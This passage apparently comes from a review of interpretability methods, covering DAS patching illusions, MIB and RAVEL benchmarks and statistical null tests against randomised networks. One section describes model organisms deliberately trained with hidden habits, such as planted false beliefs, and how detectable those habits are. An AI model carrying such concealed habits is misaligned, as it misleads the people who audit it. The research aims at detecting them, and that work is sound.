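The S-inhibition heads write the position signal before this place, and the name mover heads use it afterwards. The first check tested whether the learned direction matches the one the name movers use. An attention head scores each position by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from the other position. Makelov and colleagues calculated which small change to the residual vector would most shift the name movers' scores from one name to the other, and averaged this gradient over many sentences and three heads. The calculation involves no patching and ignores the model's final answer, so it could easily have given a different direction from DAS. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

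They then patched each direction and its parts:

| Part of the residual vector that the patch copies | Fall in logit difference | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Direction the name movers read | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| Whole residual vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The learned direction keeps most of its effect without its null-space part, and copying the whole vector also reverses the model's preference. Neither was true in the layer 8 MLP. The null-space part has some effect here because the null space is defined only for the three name mover heads, and this part can still affect other late heads.

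Makelov and colleagues next checked which components write to the direction by measuring what every attention head and MLP layer adds along it at the last word. Only the S-inhibition heads added different amounts for the two name orders. The layer 8 MLP writes this signal only when someone patches the direction learned for that MLP.

Finally, they picked passages of ordinary web text where the projection onto the direction was especially high or low, removed the direction, and recorded how the name movers' attention and the next-word probabilities changed. This is the weakest check, because passages from the two extremes can mislead in the same way as the examples that most strongly activate a neuron. A sample from the whole range would better show what the direction does outside the task.

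These checks were possible because Wang and colleagues had already traced the heads involved. For a new task, a researcher would have to do that first.

### Why a bottleneck is safer

At any one position, everything the earlier layers have computed reaches the later layers through the residual vector, so no earlier head can send the name movers a signal at the last word that bypasses a patch there. If the name movers use a position signal from that word, the residual vector must contain it, and there is a real direction for DAS to find. An MLP layer may not carry the signal, because the signal can bypass the layer in the residual stream. In that case, the only directions that work when patched are those that create an effect the layer doesn't normally have.

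The last word's vector is a bottleneck only for information at its own position, because the name movers also attend to the names. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore distinguish complete cuts, such as all positions of one layer, from partial cuts, such as a single position. In the indirect object task, copying all positions after layer 8 would reproduce the other sentence's output. "Mary" is the right answer in both sentences, so the logit difference would hardly change. Copying only the last word's vector combines one sentence's position signal with the other's name order, and the model tends to answer "John".

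A learned direction can also have a larger effect than copying the whole vector when it is at a bottleneck. Its effect there is 1.14 times as large, and a 100-dimensional subspace at the same place reduced the logit difference by 190%. The direction calculated from the name movers' attention has a smaller effect than the whole vector, at 111.5% against 123.6%. This fits Tanyel and Ayvaz's explanation, since nobody trained that direction to change the answer. The learned direction can therefore work through the right route and still exaggerate how much the model's own signal contributes.

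### Testing on a different kind of input

Makelov and colleagues tested on sentences that had new names and a new template but were otherwise much like the training sentences. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested on inputs that differed more from the training data.

They trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The task was to choose the right closing bracket when its partner was at least ten positions back. The models were perfect on familiar patterns of opening and closing, nearly perfect on new patterns, and correct about 75% of the time on deeper nesting.

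A common way to interpret a model is to simplify it by keeping only the few directions along which its activations vary most. Friedman and colleagues did this to the queries and keys of the attention head that finds the matching bracket. When they kept four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on familiar patterns. On new patterns it diverged considerably, while the original still got nearly all of them right, so relying on the simplified model would have led researchers to underestimate how well the original handles new patterns.

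Another simplification, making the head attend only to its highest-scoring position, had the opposite problem. It matched the original on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where it did slightly better.

They found a similar gap in larger models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained these on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go, simplifying one attention head at a time. The worst case was a head that seems to copy words from earlier in the text. Among characters in repeated words that the original model predicted correctly, the simplified model, with 16 of the head's 64 dimensions, agreed with it on 75% in Java but on as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. More deeply nested Java produced no clear gap, possibly because real code contains other clues to the correct bracket.

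This probably happens because a feature can vary little in the sample used for the simplification and still matter elsewhere. Friedman and colleagues used 1,000 training sequences for the bracket model. More varied data might help, but not if the feature varies little everywhere.

These were small models, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. An explanation that fails on new inputs can still be right for the original ones, though the failure limits where anyone should rely on it. Success is harder to interpret because it depends on which new inputs the researcher thought to try.

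### Models with a known answer

Researchers can test a method on a model whose mechanism they already know, either by translating a program directly into a transformer's weights or by training a network to implement a given algorithm. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a model trained to perform the indirect object task with a known circuit. Each method scores every connection in the model, and the benchmark measures the chance that a random connection from the true circuit scores higher than a random one outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

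*MIB* also covers four ordinary models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, where no true circuit is available. The tasks are indirect objects, arithmetic, questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Researchers keep a circuit, replace everything else with activations from another prompt, and calculate:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

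Here *m* is the logit difference. A circuit with *f* = 1 matches the full model, and one with *f* = 0 does no better than an empty circuit. *MIB* measures *f* for circuits of many sizes and reports both the average of *f* and its average distance from 1. If *f* is 0.8 over half the range of sizes and 1.2 over the other half, the average is 1, the same as for a perfect match, but the average distance is 0.2. The average of *f* favours circuits that leave out components opposing the answer, so it can reward values above 1. *MIB* recommends the average distance for explaining the model's full algorithm.

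A separate part of *MIB* tests methods that look for a variable inside an activation. DAS did best, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with non-linear components brought substantial improvements in a later competition on the benchmark. These improvements are hard to interpret because non-linear mappings can also match an algorithm to an untrained model. *MIB*'s private test set contains unfamiliar names and objects, so memorisation is a less likely explanation. Running the winning methods on untrained models would be a more direct test.

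### Does a direction change only what it should?

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether methods can isolate one attribute of a person, place or thing. If a direction carries only a city's continent, patching it from a sentence about Tokyo into "Paris is in the continent of" should change the answer to "Asia". The same patch in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". The *Cause* score is the share of patches that change the intended attribute correctly, and the *Iso* score is the share that leave other attributes alone. The final score is the average of the two.

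The results for Llama 2 7B, in per cent, were:

| Method | Unfamiliar entities | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the whole residual vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS trained on both criteria | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A patch that does nothing would score about 0 on Cause and 100 on Iso, because the test mostly uses prompts that the model already answers correctly. Its average would be about 50, higher than the sparse autoencoder's, so the two scores are more informative separately than averaged.

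Iso catches side effects that a test of the intended effect would miss. The DAS direction for a city's continent also changed its time zone 62% of the time. Training on both criteria removed most of these side effects, but none of the five supervised methods could separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. Since the methods have different objectives, the model itself may store these attributes together.

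Neither score can detect a dormant pathway that changes only the intended attribute. Huang and colleagues also warn that the ranking of techniques may differ for models with another architecture or training method, and they recommend repeating the test on each new model.

### How much depends on the test model?

Researchers who study hidden behaviours often use *model organisms*, which are models trained to have a known habit. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the training method affects how easily others can find the habit. They trained 61 models with about a billion parameters each, using seven methods. The habits were treating false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food and mentioning submarines in military contexts.

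A stronger habit is easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training until models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Nearly all the models showed it at a rate within six percentage points of a reference model's. They then applied four interpretability methods, including the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

Success at finding habits still varied greatly between training methods, and the method that made them easiest to find depended on the habit, the interpretability method and the model family. Habits were often harder to find when the researchers mixed the relevant examples into the model's original training data, which is more realistic than adding a separate round of training at the end. They were generally much harder to find in another 96 models, which had learned the habit from text written by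 a model that already had it.

A method may therefore find a planted habit partly because of how somebody planted it. The models were small and the habits harmless, so the size of the effect could differ for other models and habits. People who build a model organism also know its habit but usually not the mechanism behind it, so they can tell whether a method found the habit, but not whether its account of the mechanism is right.

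### Testing against random computation

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has a similar problem and needs similar statistical safeguards.

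Their main proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. It is a simplified model of the network, inferred from limited data, so researchers should report how uncertain it is and whether other explanations would fit equally well. A more basic safeguard, which they consider a low bar, is to run the same analysis on *B* randomised networks and calculate a p-value:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

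The lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, with 20 random networks and about 0.01 with 100. Makelov and colleagues' experiment with a random MLP resembles this test with one random network (B = 1). The direction in the random MLP had a larger effect than the trained direction, so p = (1 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 1. If its effect had been smaller, the p-value would still have been 0.5, so a single random network could not have given strong evidence for the trained direction.

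Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three kinds of probe. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers passed. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the token vectors and survives passing through randomised layers.

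In the third experiment, the probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The researchers kept the trained token vectors and randomised only the layers. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's last layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training had added something beyond the token vectors. Randomising the token vectors as well would instead have tested whether the model had learned anything about location at all.

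One recommended way to measure uncertainty is to report how much a result varies with the data, the random seed and the choices made in the analysis. But more precise measurements don't help when several explanations fit equally well. Suppose a network copies its input *X*, which is 0 or 1, into two units *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A circuit with only *A* and a circuit with only *B* both reproduce every output, so no amount of ordinary data can distinguish them. Setting *A* to 1 when *X* is 0 does distinguish them, because the network then outputs 1 while the circuit with only *B* predicts 0. Only the circuit with both units predicts the results of all such interventions. In a large network, it is hard to know which intervention to try.

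A significant result doesn't rule out every illusion, because a probe can score higher on the trained model than on any random network by picking up information that the model learned but doesn't use for the behaviour in question. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, which aims to find hypotheses rather than test them.

### The checks compared

The table starts with checks that need little extra work and ends with those that need new datasets, a traced circuit or a specially built model.

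| Check | Illusion it can detect | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching at a bottleneck | Avoids layers that the signal bypasses | An excess; signals at other positions | Almost none, but the location is less specific |
| Row-space test | An effect that depends on variation the next step discards | Dormant pathways that don't rely on a null space | One extra patch per pair |
| Three-step check against whole-state patching | An excess; an effect at a place that normally has none | A false route with the same effect as the whole state | Up to five patched runs per pair |
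| Control task | A probe that learns the labels by itself | Information that is present but unused | One more probe |
| Several datasets and the full activation range | A label that fits only one corpus or the strongest examples | Whether the neuron affects the output | More text to run and label |
| Untrained networks and other statistical null tests | A result that needs no learned mechanism | Learned but unused information; rival explanations | About 20 repeats of the analysis |
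| A different kind of input | An explanation that works only on familiar data | A false route that works on the new data too | New test sets |
| Isolating one attribute, as in *RAVEL* | A direction that also changes other attributes | A false route that changes only the right attribute | Labelled prompts for every related attribute |
| Finding what writes and reads the direction | A direction that no component normally uses to pass the signal | Routes through components nobody has traced | A circuit analysis of the task |
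| Models with a known circuit | A method that finds the wrong mechanism | Problems that arise only in ordinary models | Building and checking the models |
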